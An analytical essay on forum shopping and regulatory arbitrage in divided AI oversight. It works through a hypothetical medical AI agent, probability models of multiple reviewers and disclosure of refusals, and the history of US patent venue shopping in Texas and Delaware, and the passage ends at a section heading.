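# Forum shopping for lenient approval in divided AI oversight

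## What choosing the reviewer means

Forum shopping is choosing, from several bodies that could decide a matter, the one most likely to give the decision you want. The term comes from litigation, where a party with a choice of courts files in the one it expects to favor its case. It also applies to approvals. A bank can choose its supervisor, a drug company can choose the ethics board for a trial, and an AI developer may find that several bodies have the power to approve its system.

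Suppose a developer has built a medical advice agent, software that talks with patients, reads their records and recommends treatment, including changes of dose. Inside the company, either the product safety team or the health team can approve it. Outside, two federal agencies each have a plausible claim to authority over it, and several states run schemes for trying such products on patients. The developer has heard that the health team seldom refuses anything, that one agency is more lenient than the other, and that one state is keen on pilots. These teams, agencies and states are all reviewers, meaning bodies whose approval, certificate or favourable opinion a developer needs or wants.

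Although the case is made up, AI oversight really is divided. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), it had authorised about 1,450 of them by June 2026, apparently none built on generative AI, and some people wanted other agencies to share the oversight. Utah also approves its own pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new ones that could end with AI providing care plans and medications without human review. In the European Union, national authorities apply much of the AI Act, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. California law provides for private AI auditors, and the big AI companies run internal reviews before any external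 ones.

### What counts as forum shopping

Lawyers have never agreed on a definition of forum shopping. Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, finds three in use. The broad one covers any choice of the most favourable court, by either side. The second is based on motive and covers only illegitimate choices. For instance, the federal appeals court in New York gives less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court if the plaintiff probably made it "for forum-shopping reasons". The rarest definition is the improper use of a court with little connection to the dispute.

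Bookman objects that the motive-based definition is circular, and one case in the article shows how. A plane built in Pennsylvania crashed in Scotland, and the victims' relatives sued in a California state court. The manufacturers had the case moved to federal court and then to Pennsylvania, where they successfully argued that it belonged in Scotland. Both sides sought a better court at every step, but the only choice that drew criticism was the relatives' preference for American judges over Scottish ones.

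A workable definition of forum shopping is choosing among reviewers with authority over the same matter because the chooser expects one of them to decide more favourably. This definition requires a specific motive but does not assign blame, so one can ask whether a developer expected an easier approval without first settling whether it cheated. The motive is still hard to prove, since developers rarely write such expectations down.

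Regulatory arbitrage, a close relative of forum shopping, means changing location, legal form or product label so that a lighter set of rules applies. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms shortly before the EU's new privacy law took effect so that its American headquarters, under looser law, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users instead of its Irish office. A forum shopper stays under the same rules but changes who applies them. If two states use the same safety test and one state's officials pass more products, taking the medical agent to that state is forum shopping. If that state has no test, taking the agent there is arbitrage. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which AI providers pick among national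 sandboxes, the supervised schemes for testing products under adapted rules. Those sandboxes all sit under one AI Act, so where only the officials' practice differs, picking among them is forum shopping.

An ordinary appeal also gives the developer a second chance, but it goes to a higher body that has the first decision in front of it and can replace it. A shopper goes to a reviewer of equal rank that may never learn of the refusal. American regulators met this problem with institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects. In 1998 the health department's inspector general had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board switched to another without telling it. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice on whether to require disclosure, noted that the inspector general had never called it wrong to challenge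 a refusal or to ask a second board. The worry was that the second board would not know of the first one's concerns.

Choosing a reviewer for its expertise or speed differs, at least on paper, from choosing it for its leniency. Suppose the health team takes two weeks and approves nine in ten products like the medical agent, while the safety team takes three months and approves half. The developer picks the health team and says it wants to launch by spring. One test is whether it would have picked the same team if both approved at the same rate. If so, speed is enough to explain the choice. But it might also have picked that team if both were equally slow. In that case leniency would also be enough to explain the choice, and no inquiry into motive could separate the two reasons. Motive matters for deciding whether to blame the developer, but it makes no difference to the patients, because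 either way the agent was reviewed by the team that refuses least often.

Speed and leniency may not be separate qualities, since a team that checks less will finish sooner. Delay in handling a complaint can also be a kind of leniency. Bookman describes an Austrian law student who took privacy complaints about Facebook to the Irish regulator, grew tired of waiting, withdrew most of them and sued in Austria. In an article on the politics of AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the same regulator as captured by technology companies. If they are right, the delay that drove the student away benefited Facebook.

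A panel of heart specialists might approve an agent that generalists would refuse, because the generalists misjudge the risk. Leniency here means a reviewer's tendency to approve cases that others applying the same standard would refuse, whether or not those others are right. In a 2002 notice, the FDA observed that a duty to disclose only refusals may presume that a refusal is more likely to be correct than an approval. It added that news of a badly founded decision could push the next board into a "defensive" decision of its own.

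### Four ways to do it

The simplest form is to pick the lenient reviewer at the start. Mary Garvey Algero's *In Defense of Forum Shopping* (1999) calls the choice "horizontal" when all the available courts belong to one system, and a choice between two teams in one company clearly fits that description. This form also leaves the least trace, because the safety team never sees the medical agent and there is no refusal for anyone to find.

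Trying again after a refusal, which Bookman calls "forum hopping", leaves a record, though perhaps not where the next reviewer will look. The next attempt can also come from a different applicant. In 2002 the FDA asked what should happen if a researcher knew that a board had rejected a colleague's identical protocol. Different hospitals could likewise submit the medical agent to one state after another, and each could truthfully report that it had never been refused.

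A developer can also move to another country. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may take their work to a country with fewer restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of relocation "regulatory arbitrage". Just threatening to move can be useful too. Lancieri and colleagues describe companies playing jurisdictions off against each other to shape the rules as well as to escape them.

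Relabelling a product does not require the developer to move. Under US law, software is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle without any connection to disease. Nor is some software that advises professionals who can check the basis of the advice themselves. The medical agent's developer could remove the references to illness and sell the agent as a wellness coach, or address its recommendations to doctors. In January 2026, the FDA narrowed its oversight of both kinds of product (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*), which gave developers more room to relabel. Relabelling is arbitrage when it brings lighter rules and forum shopping when it brings only a friendlier reviewer, though it often brings both.

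Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that sorts medical AI products into three classes, according to how far the software may go before a clinician steps in. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes a decision. A "directive" system acts first, under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A developer would have an obvious reason to have a doctor click to approve each output and call the product assistive. Utah's drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the bill defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it.

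### The argument and where it can fail

The case for worrying about any of this rests on four premises.

1. Reviewers differ in leniency.
2. The developer can choose among them.
3. An approval is portable, meaning that other places or bodies must accept it.
4. The developer knows which reviewer is lenient and gains by going there.

If all four conditions hold, a product that most reviewers would refuse still gets approved, and the most lenient reviewer an applicant can reach sets the effective standard everywhere. This can happen without any reviewer changing its behaviour. A race to the bottom, in which reviewers lower their standards to attract or keep applicants, is a separate claim that also assumes reviewers want the business.

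Raw approval rates cannot show that one team is more lenient than the other. The health team might approve nine products in ten only because it sees easier products. If both teams would reach the same answer on the same product, the premise that one is more lenient is false.

A developer cannot choose its reviewer when a rule or a lottery assigns one. It also has no choice when it needs every reviewer's approval instead of just one, since the strictest reviewer then decides. Even when the law allows a choice, practical obstacles may prevent it. Pollman argues that arbitrage is not more common partly because laws come in bundles. A company that moves for one lenient rule also takes on the rest of the place's law, and may lose access to investors and skilled staff. The ability to choose also depends on power. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp,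 2020) notes that among states, the United States has led most of the successful shifts from one international body to another.

Approval isn't portable when each place decides for itself, for example if Utah's approval of the medical agent carries no weight in Nevada. *Regulatory Markets (2023)* proposes a halfway arrangement in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose among them. In its worked example, country A licenses all seven regulators, country B only numbers 1 to 6, and country C only numbers 4 to 7. A company that picks regulator 1 can sell in A and B, while one that picks regulator 4 can sell in all three. The design deliberately allows both choice and portability, and each country can protect itself by leaving a regulator off its list. Marwala's remedy for arbitrage, safety certificates that countries recognise across borders, needs a similar safeguard.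 Without one, a company could get a certificate from a lenient country and use it in stricter ones.

That leaves knowledge and gain. A developer who knows how reviewers differ does not always gain most from the lenient one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), the owner of a product picks a certifier, the certifier gives an opinion, and users then decide whether to adopt the product. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users. Roughly, the developer compares *p* × *V* across reviewers, where *p* is the chance of approval and *V* is what the approval is worth. Suppose the lenient agency approves the medical agent with probability 0.8 and hospitals value its approval at $1 million, while the strict agency's figures are 0.4 and $3 million. The strict agency then offers the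 higher expected value, $1.2 million against $0.8 million. If the law makes every approval count the same, *V* is equal for both agencies and the lenient one offers more. Portability therefore spreads the lenient decision and also removes a reason to seek a strict one.

The opportunity to shop for a reviewer does not prove that anyone does so. When the FDA asked about shopping for ethics boards, it received 55 comments, most of them from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of it and did not think it a significant problem. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) dropped the idea of a disclosure rule, concluding that board shopping either did not happen or did not matter enough to justify one. This is only weak evidence that shopping is rare, because researchers who had quietly switched boards had no reason to comment, and without a disclosure rule the boards could hardly have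 noticed. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say that shopping is common.

### The case for several reviewers

A single reviewer could also cause problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less regulatory experimentation and less freedom to fit rules to local conditions among the drawbacks of international coordination. A state where patients wait months for a doctor might accept a risk from the medical agent that a state with plenty of clinics would not, and both could be right. Lancieri and colleagues call tolerable differences of this kind "benign fragmentation". However, local fit is a poor argument for letting approvals carry over between states, because one state's shortage of doctors is no reason for another state to accept the product.

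A stronger argument for divided oversight is that it allows experiments. Utah's pilots could produce evidence that no committee would have had in advance, and other states can wait for it. A central body would also take time to build, at least between countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Forum shoppers also sometimes want stricter rules. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on autonomous weapons threatened to take the issue to another forum, as earlier campaigners had done to get a treaty banning landmines.

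Then there is protection against one body's mistakes. Bookman cites Justice Robert Jackson's point that a choice of courts makes it likelier that at least one will vindicate a person's rights, and a developer with a sound product and an obtuse reviewer could say the same. Cihon and colleagues add that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, whereas a divided system fails outright only if all its parts fail together. (They also concede that powerful actors can afford to send people to every forum.)

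How much protection divided oversight gives, and to whom, depends on whether a developer needs one approval or all of them. If either of two agencies can approve the medical agent, the second protects the developer when the first wrongly refuses, but it does nothing for patients when the first wrongly approves. If both must approve, the second agency protects patients from the first's wrongful approval but can't help the developer after a wrongful refusal. The approval rule also affects how hard the reviewers are to capture. A developer who needs every signature has to win over every reviewer. If one portable approval is enough, the developer has to win over only the weakest, so dividing the work makes capture easier.

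## How extra reviewers change the odds of approval

Adding reviewers changes what gets approved even if every reviewer is honest and equally careful. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how people's errors in choosing projects, such as rejecting good ones and accepting bad ones, combine under different company structures. They compared two extremes: a "polyarchy", where any unit can approve a project on its own, and a "hierarchy", where every level must approve it. A developer who can go from reviewer to reviewer until one says yes is dealing with a polyarchy.

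### One approval or all of them

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers approves a certain kind of system with probability *p*, and that they err independently, so that one reviewer's mistake about a system does not make another's more likely. Because the probabilities then multiply, all *n* reviewers refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one approval is enough, the system gets through unless all of them refuse, so its chance of approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If every reviewer must approve, its chance is *p*ⁿ.

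In a hypothetical example, a reviewer approves 10% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones, and 20% of applicants are unsafe. Out of 1,000 applicants, a single reviewer approves 20 of the 200 unsafe systems and 640 of the 800 safe ones, so 3% of the approved systems are unsafe. If there are five such reviewers and any one approval is enough, an unsafe system's chance of approval rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Nearly every safe system is approved too, but the unsafe share of approved systems still triples to 9%, even though no reviewer has become more lenient. If all five must approve, only one unsafe system in 100,000 passes, but only 33% of safe systems do (0.8⁵).

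There are rules in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees in which every member looks at every project and some minimum number must approve. With the same five reviewers, their formula gives these results:

| Approvals needed | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe share of approved systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 80% | 3% |
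| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% | under 0.001% |

The best rule depends on how much harm an unsafe system does compared with the benefit of a safe one. If all five reviewers looked at all 1,000 applicants, about 71 systems would get exactly one approval, and 66 of those would be unsafe. Requiring a second approval would exclude all 71. Approving them makes sense only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than about 8% of the benefit from a safe one. By the same method, requiring three approvals is best when the harm is between roughly 3 and 100 times the benefit, and requiring all five is best only above about 3,600 times. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the number of approvals required should rise as the applicants get worse.

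Reviews also cost money and time, which is the main argument against large committees. Five reviews for each of 1,000 applicants makes 5,000 reviews, compared with only about 1,800 when developers go from one reviewer to the next and stop at the first approval. But because refused systems return for more reviews, an unsafe system needs 4.1 reviews on average and a safe one 1.25. Unsafe systems therefore make up 45% of the cases reviewers see, although they are only 20% of all systems. A reviewer who assumes that one case in five is unsafe will underestimate the risk by more than half.

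Sah and Stiglitz were describing units of one organisation with a common goal, and some of their assumptions suit AI review poorly. They assume that a project arrives at a unit of their polyarchy at random, but an AI developer can choose where to apply first. They also treat the quality of projects as fixed, but an easy regime may attract worse applicants. Under the one-of-five rule, 21% of approved systems would be unsafe if 40% of applicants were unsafe instead of 20%. Finally, they assume that a project stays the same from one unit to the next. After a refusal, an AI developer may fix the fault that led to it, so that the second reviewer sees a better system, or may only learn what reviewers look for.

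### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz point out that if evaluation were free, an organisation could select projects without any error by adding evaluators and adjusting the rule. That holds only if the evaluators' errors are independent. Five reviewers who all rely on the developer's own test results will all miss whatever the tests missed. If the five always reach the same verdict, they are equivalent to one reviewer, so 10% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones pass under every rule in the table.

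Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere between always agreeing and judging independently. Suppose that half the time all five reach the same verdict because they rely on the same evidence, and half the time they judge independently. If one approval is enough, 25% of unsafe systems get through, compared with 41% if the reviewers were always independent, so shared errors make shopping less rewarding. But if all five must approve, 5% of unsafe systems get through instead of one in 100,000, so shared errors also remove most of the protection that the extra approvals would provide. Anyone who offers five approvals as evidence that an AI system is safe should be able to say what each reviewer checked that the others did not.

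Reviewers can also make the same errors because of the product itself. Suppose a tenth of unsafe systems have a flaw no reviewer can find, while the rest have flaws every reviewer finds. Each reviewer still passes 10% of unsafe systems, but a developer rejected by one reviewer gains nothing by trying another. So a reviewer's error rate alone isn't enough to work out how much a developer could gain by trying elsewhere. That would require having several reviewers assess the same systems and seeing where they disagree.

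### When one reviewer is more lenient

In the earlier example, the reviewers were all alike, so the developer could only rely on luck. Suppose instead that four reviewers each pass 5% of unsafe systems and the fifth passes 40%. A developer who knows which one is lenient goes there first and has a 40% chance of getting an unsafe system approved. That is about the same chance as five blind attempts gave before.

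Assigning reviewers at random, as some courts do with judges, lowers an unsafe system's chance of approval to 12%, the average for the five reviewers. The lenient reviewer is no stricter than before and still receives one unsafe system in five. If that reviewer adopted the others' standard, the chance of approval would be 5%.

Random assignment also depends on the first decision being final. If a refused developer gets one more random draw from the remaining reviewers, an unsafe system's chance of approval rises to 23%. If the developer can pay the fees and wait long enough to try all five, the chance is 51%, whether or not it knows which reviewers are lenient.

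These figures leave out safe systems, whose developers also have reasons to seek out the lenient reviewer. It may mistakenly refuse fewer safe systems. The fact that many developers choose the same reviewer therefore does not show that they have problems to hide.

### What an earlier refusal reveals

A developer on its fifth attempt would rather not mention the first four. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the silence is worth. Go back to the five identical reviewers. The first one refuses 90% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, so among refused systems the unsafe share is

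(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe before any review. One reviewer refuses it, and a second, who doesn't know about the refusal, approves it. She would put the chance that it is unsafe at 3%, the usual figure for systems she approves. Given the earlier refusal, the chance is actually 12%. If four reviewers refuse the system before a fifth approves it, the chance is 93%.

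The benefit of telling a reviewer about earlier refusals depends on how she uses the information. Suppose reviewers will not approve a system if, after their own assessment, they think it more than 15% likely to be unsafe. They could then approve a system with one earlier refusal (12% likely to be unsafe) but not one with two (39%), so a developer would have two attempts instead of five. The share of unsafe systems approved would fall from 41% to 19%, and the share of safe ones from nearly all to 96%. Among 1,000 applicants, a legal duty to disclose refusals would prevent about 44 unsafe approvals and about 32 safe ones. If the reviewers' limit were 10%, one refusal would rule out later approval, and the results would be the same as with a single reviewer.

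The 53% figure depends on how informative the refusal is. A refusal carries little information if the reviewer turns nearly everything down, or if the developer has since fixed the problem. The formula also leaves out the FDA's worry that news of a refusal could make the next ethics board defensive. In the calculation, the second reviewer combines the refusal with her own assessment. If she copies the first reviewer instead, her review adds no new information.

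A refusal without reasons also gives the next reviewer little evidence. Sah and Stiglitz limited their decision-makers to passing on a yes or a no, because sharing everything would take too many resources. AI reviewers could share their findings as well. If the first reviewer reported that the medical agent sometimes doubled a dose, the second could test for that.

### When buyers can tell certifiers apart

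The arithmetic above counts every approval equally. In Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, a tough certifier's approval counts for more. Surprisingly, owners of weak products in this model choose tougher certifiers than owners of strong products do.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) sets out a simple version of the model. A product is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to its users, where *a* is its apparent strength, which everyone can see; *b* is its hidden quality, which nobody knows until a certifier studies it; and *c* is a concession the owner can add, such as free licensing. The certifier endorses the product if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A friendly certifier has a high *α*, so it accepts a lower *b*. Users know how friendly the certifier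 is, so they work out the average hidden quality of the products it would endorse. They adopt the product if *a* + *c* plus that average is at least zero.

Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and the owner makes no concessions. A product with an apparent strength of −2 needs an endorsement that implies an average hidden quality of +2. A certifier that refuses only products below −6 is strict enough, and the owner has an 80% chance of passing. If the apparent strength is −6, the endorsement must imply an average of +6. That requires a certifier that refuses everything below +2, and the chance of passing falls to 40%. The owner accepts the worse odds because users would ignore an easier certificate.

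Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As the theory predicts, the bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and the pattern was clearer in fields with many rival bodies. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the study compared the bodies' rules rather than tracking where individual owners applied. It also covered only bodies that had survived.

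Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about AI. First, the owner doesn't know the product's hidden quality either, so no one in the model tries to get a product he knows is unsafe past review, but AI developers often know far more about their systems than a reviewer can learn in a few weeks. Second, the users who decide whether to trust the certificate are also the ones who suffer if it is wrong, but with the medical agent, a hospital buys the product and patients bear much of the risk.

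Buyers who know how strict each certifier is may still not know which certifiers have already refused the product. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) studied this problem in *Fear of Rejection?*, with academic journals as their main example. A paper that a leading journal rejects goes to a lesser one, whose readers never learn of the rejection. In the model, products are high quality, low quality or "abysmal", and sellers don't know which theirs is. Top-tier certifiers approve only high-quality products, while second-tier certifiers refuse only abysmal ones. A seller can take the safer route of going straight to the second tier, or try the top tier first and move down after a refusal.

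Sellers who try for the top tier first make the second-tier certificate less valuable for everyone. Suppose half of the acceptable products are high quality. If every seller applied directly to the second tier, half of the products certified there would be high quality. If half the sellers try the top tier first, their high-quality products are certified there and the rest move to the second tier. Only a third of second-tier products are now high quality. Buyers think less of the second-tier certificate as a result, which gives the remaining sellers a reason to try the top tier too.

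Certifiers could stop this by publishing their refusals, but any certifier that did so would put off applicants. Farhi and colleagues attribute the secrecy to sellers choosing their certifiers, not to sellers paying them. They get much the same results when certifiers charge nothing and only want a large share of the market. If they are right, making AI review free would not make refusals public. A public agency that wanted to attract developers would have the same reason to keep its refusals secret.

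They are less enthusiastic about forcing certifiers to disclose. Disclosure never hurts sellers as a group, because it discourages the gamble that devalues the second-tier certificate, but it might hurt buyers. If more sellers play safe, fewer products go through the test that separates the best from the acceptable, and sellers who can invest in quality may invest less.

This seems to conflict with the Bayes calculation, where disclosure kept out more unsafe systems than safe ones. The results differ because the two models assume certifiers make different mistakes. In Farhi and colleagues' model, every certifier catches every abysmal product, and two certifiers of the same tier always agree, so a seller gains nothing from a second try at the same standard. Their doubts about disclosure concern how well buyers can rank products that are all good enough to sell. The main fear in AI review is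 that an abysmal product will slip through, and the Bayes calculation is the better guide to that risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies even when no applicant is shopping for approval. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty well-meaning nations that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases them, so the planet cools. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

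Their formula is the same as Sah and Stiglitz's, with different labels. Each agent estimates an action's value with some random error, and *p* is the chance of judging a harmful action to be good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of making this mistake, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

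The unilateralist's curse applies to AI review when one approval is enough. Even if every reviewer is honest and cares only about safety, together they will approve too many unsafe systems. In the original curse, nobody steers the decision towards the most optimistic agent, but a developer can look for the most optimistic reviewer and go there first. The problem is therefore worse than in the original curse when reviewers differ and developers know how they differ.

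Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including pooling information and reasoning, though the agents may still disagree afterwards. Each agent can also require a higher estimated value before acting, because its decision to act only matters when the others have held back. In one version of the model, this threshold rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. Five reviewers who wanted to pass no more than 10% of unsafe systems between them would each have to pass only about 2%, and would presumably refuse more safe systems as a result. They would also need to know how many other reviewers the developer could try. A later forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, considers agents who learn from how the others behave, but reviewers can learn from one another's refusals only if they hear about them.

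Another remedy is to take the decision away from individuals. A majority vote came close to the best possible result in the paper's five-agent example. Letting the tallest agent decide also did fairly well, because height is unrelated to optimism, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that anyone would adopt this rule. Assigning reviewers at random works for the same reason. Existing law can also settle who decides, but the same problem may then arise between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

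The curse also works in reverse, when any one member can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The same problem occurs in the five-reviewer example, where requiring unanimity blocks two thirds of safe systems.

They also raise a doubt about their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to the papers. They reply that people may remember dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

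A developer could similarly argue for keeping several reviewers because, if each is too cautious, giving applicants more chances corrects for it. In the example, accepting approval from any one of five reviewers, rather than relying on a single reviewer, gets 160 more safe systems approved, along with 62 more unsafe ones. But requiring two approvals out of five still gets 155 more safe systems approved than the single reviewer did, and slightly fewer unsafe ones. So excessive caution is a reason to have more reviewers look at a system, but not to make one approval enough.

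## Choosing a court or a judge

American patent owners are the best-documented forum shoppers, because court filings are public and researchers can count who sued where. For two decades, patent suits have clustered in one favoured court after another.

### How a plaintiff picks a judge

The United States has 94 federal trial courts, called districts, and venue rules determine which of them may hear a case. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) traces patent owners' freedom to choose a district to 1988, when Congress loosened those rules. From then on, a patent owner could sue a company in almost any district where the company's products were on sale. A national brand could be sued nearly anywhere, and a ruling in one district affected sales of the product in all of them.

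Many districts contain several divisions, each with its own courthouse, and some districts assign a case to a judge who sits in the division where the plaintiff filed it. If only one judge sits there, choosing the courthouse means choosing the judge. In the Eastern District of Texas, plaintiffs picked a division from a drop-down menu, and a public order set out each judge's share of the cases from each division. A patent owner who selected the town of Marshall in 2006 had a 70% chance of getting Judge T. John Ward. By 2009 the chance was 100%. Patent suits almost never had a closer connection to one division than to another, but in 2010 and most of 2011, 96% of the district's patent defendants were sued in Marshall or Tyler, where Ward and one colleague took most of the cases. When Ward retired, the suits moved to that colleague.

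### From Marshall to Waco and back

Eastern Texas received the most patent suits in six of the eight years from 2007 to 2014. After 2015 the lead passed to Delaware, then to Western Texas, and then back again:

| Period | Busiest court | Share of US patent suits |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Eastern Texas | 13% |
| 2012 | Eastern Texas | 23% |
| 2014 | Eastern Texas | 28% |
| First half of 2015 | Eastern Texas | 44% |
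| First half of 2018 | Delaware | 20% (Eastern Texas 12%) |
| 2021 | Western Texas | 24% |
| 2025 | Eastern Texas | 28% (Western Texas 12%) |

The shares up to 2015 come from Klerman and Reilly. The later ones come from Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018), Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment System* (2022) and Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. Part of the rise to 23% in 2012 comes from counting cases rather than defendants. Patent owners in Eastern Texas often sued many unrelated companies in one case, so in 2010 the district had 10% of the cases but 25% of the defendants. After Congress stopped the practice in September 2011, they filed separate suits.

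The U.S. Supreme Court's *TC Heartland LLC v. Kraft Foods Group Brands LLC* (2017) took away much of patent owners' freedom to choose a court. Kraft had sued an Indiana company in Delaware, which accounted for about 2% of the company's sales of the disputed product. The Court held that, for patent suits, an American company "resides" only in the state where it is incorporated. A patent owner must sue there, or in a district where the company has infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. Eastern Texas's share of patent suits fell from more than 40% to 10% within a few years, according to the law firm Finnegan. Some of the suits moved to Delaware, where most big American companies are incorporated.

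In September 2018, a former patent litigator named Alan Albright became the only district judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Many technology companies have offices in Austin, which is in the same district, so patent owners could still sue them in Waco. Albright told patent lawyers in speeches and interviews that he wanted their cases. He also set early trial dates, which help patent owners because the patent office often declines to re-examine a patent when a trial is due first. The whole district had been getting about 17 patent suits a quarter, and it got about 140 a quarter over the next three years. Goodwin reports that by 2021 Albright alone was handling 23% of the country's patent suits.

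In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco go to one of twelve judges at random. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, used the change as a natural experiment, comparing the district's filings with those elsewhere. Albright's share of new, unrelated Waco patent cases fell from 100% to 11%, and the district's monthly filings fell from 76 to about 22.

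In their model, a lottery could have such a large effect because a patent owner who loses in court may lose the patent too, and Albright made that less likely. Let *w* be the owner's chance of winning, *N* the cost of losing the patent, and *h* and *l* the chances that a failed suit ends in that loss before another judge and before Albright. Getting Albright for certain adds (1 − *w*)(*h* − *l*)*N*/2 to the settlement the owner can expect. With the paper's illustrative values (*w* = ½, *h* = ¼, *l* = ⅛, and *N* twice the sum at stake), the addition is about 6% of that sum. A one-in-ten chance of Albright adds only 0.6%. Owners of weak but valuable patents have the most to lose, so suing may no longer be worth the risk for them, and they were disproportionately likely to leave.

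The order left a gap because new suits over a patent that was already before Albright could still go to him, and he had hundreds of open cases. He therefore still received 40% of the district's patent suits in 2023, according to Sterne Kessler's *Judge Shopping Policy Revisal May Make Issue Worse*. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order re Patent Cases* (2024) continued the lottery in a new version, which the chief judge designed partly to close this gap.

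The second gap was that the draw did not cover patent cases filed in Midland, in the same district, as Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* pointed out. A week after the lottery began, Midland's judge, David Counts, adopted a standing order for patent cases based largely on Albright's, according to RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright's Playbook*. Counts had seen virtually no patent cases before, but RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Stayed on Top in Q3* (2025) shows him ranked second in the country by the third quarter of 2025. Anderson and Gugliuzza (2020), in *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases*, had already proposed requiring random assignment by law and tying venue to divisions instead of whole districts. Either measure would have covered Midland as well as Waco.

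Closing Waco to forum shoppers did not, at first, send most of them to other courts. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear rise in patent suits in other courts by October 2023 and concluded that most of the suits missing from Waco were not being filed anywhere. Two of these researchers had funding from a trade group for technology companies, which are frequent targets of patent suits. The result fits an earlier finding by two members of the same team. In *Welcome to Waco!*, Helmers and Love (2025) found that the chance to pick Albright had brought suits that nobody would otherwise have filed.

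The later figures look more like displacement. Eastern Texas, which had kept its assignment rules, received 1,245 patent suits in 2025, nearly double its total two years earlier. Judge Rodney Gilstrap of Marshall took 19% of all new American patent suits that year, not far below Albright's peak share, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes plaintiffs fleeing from one Texas court to the other. But the Waco order cannot account for all of the growth, since patent filings rose by 12% nationally in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, filings were 21.6% lower than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026).

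Closing one route thus seems to have ended suits that were worth filing only before a particular judge and, after a delay, sent some of the others to the next most predictable courtroom. Plaintiffs have continued to look for predictable courtrooms. Albright announced in April 2026 that he would step down in August, and in May a new assignment order made Midland an option for plaintiffs who want to know their judge in advance, according to Scherer (2026), in *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback*.

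### Courts that compete for cases

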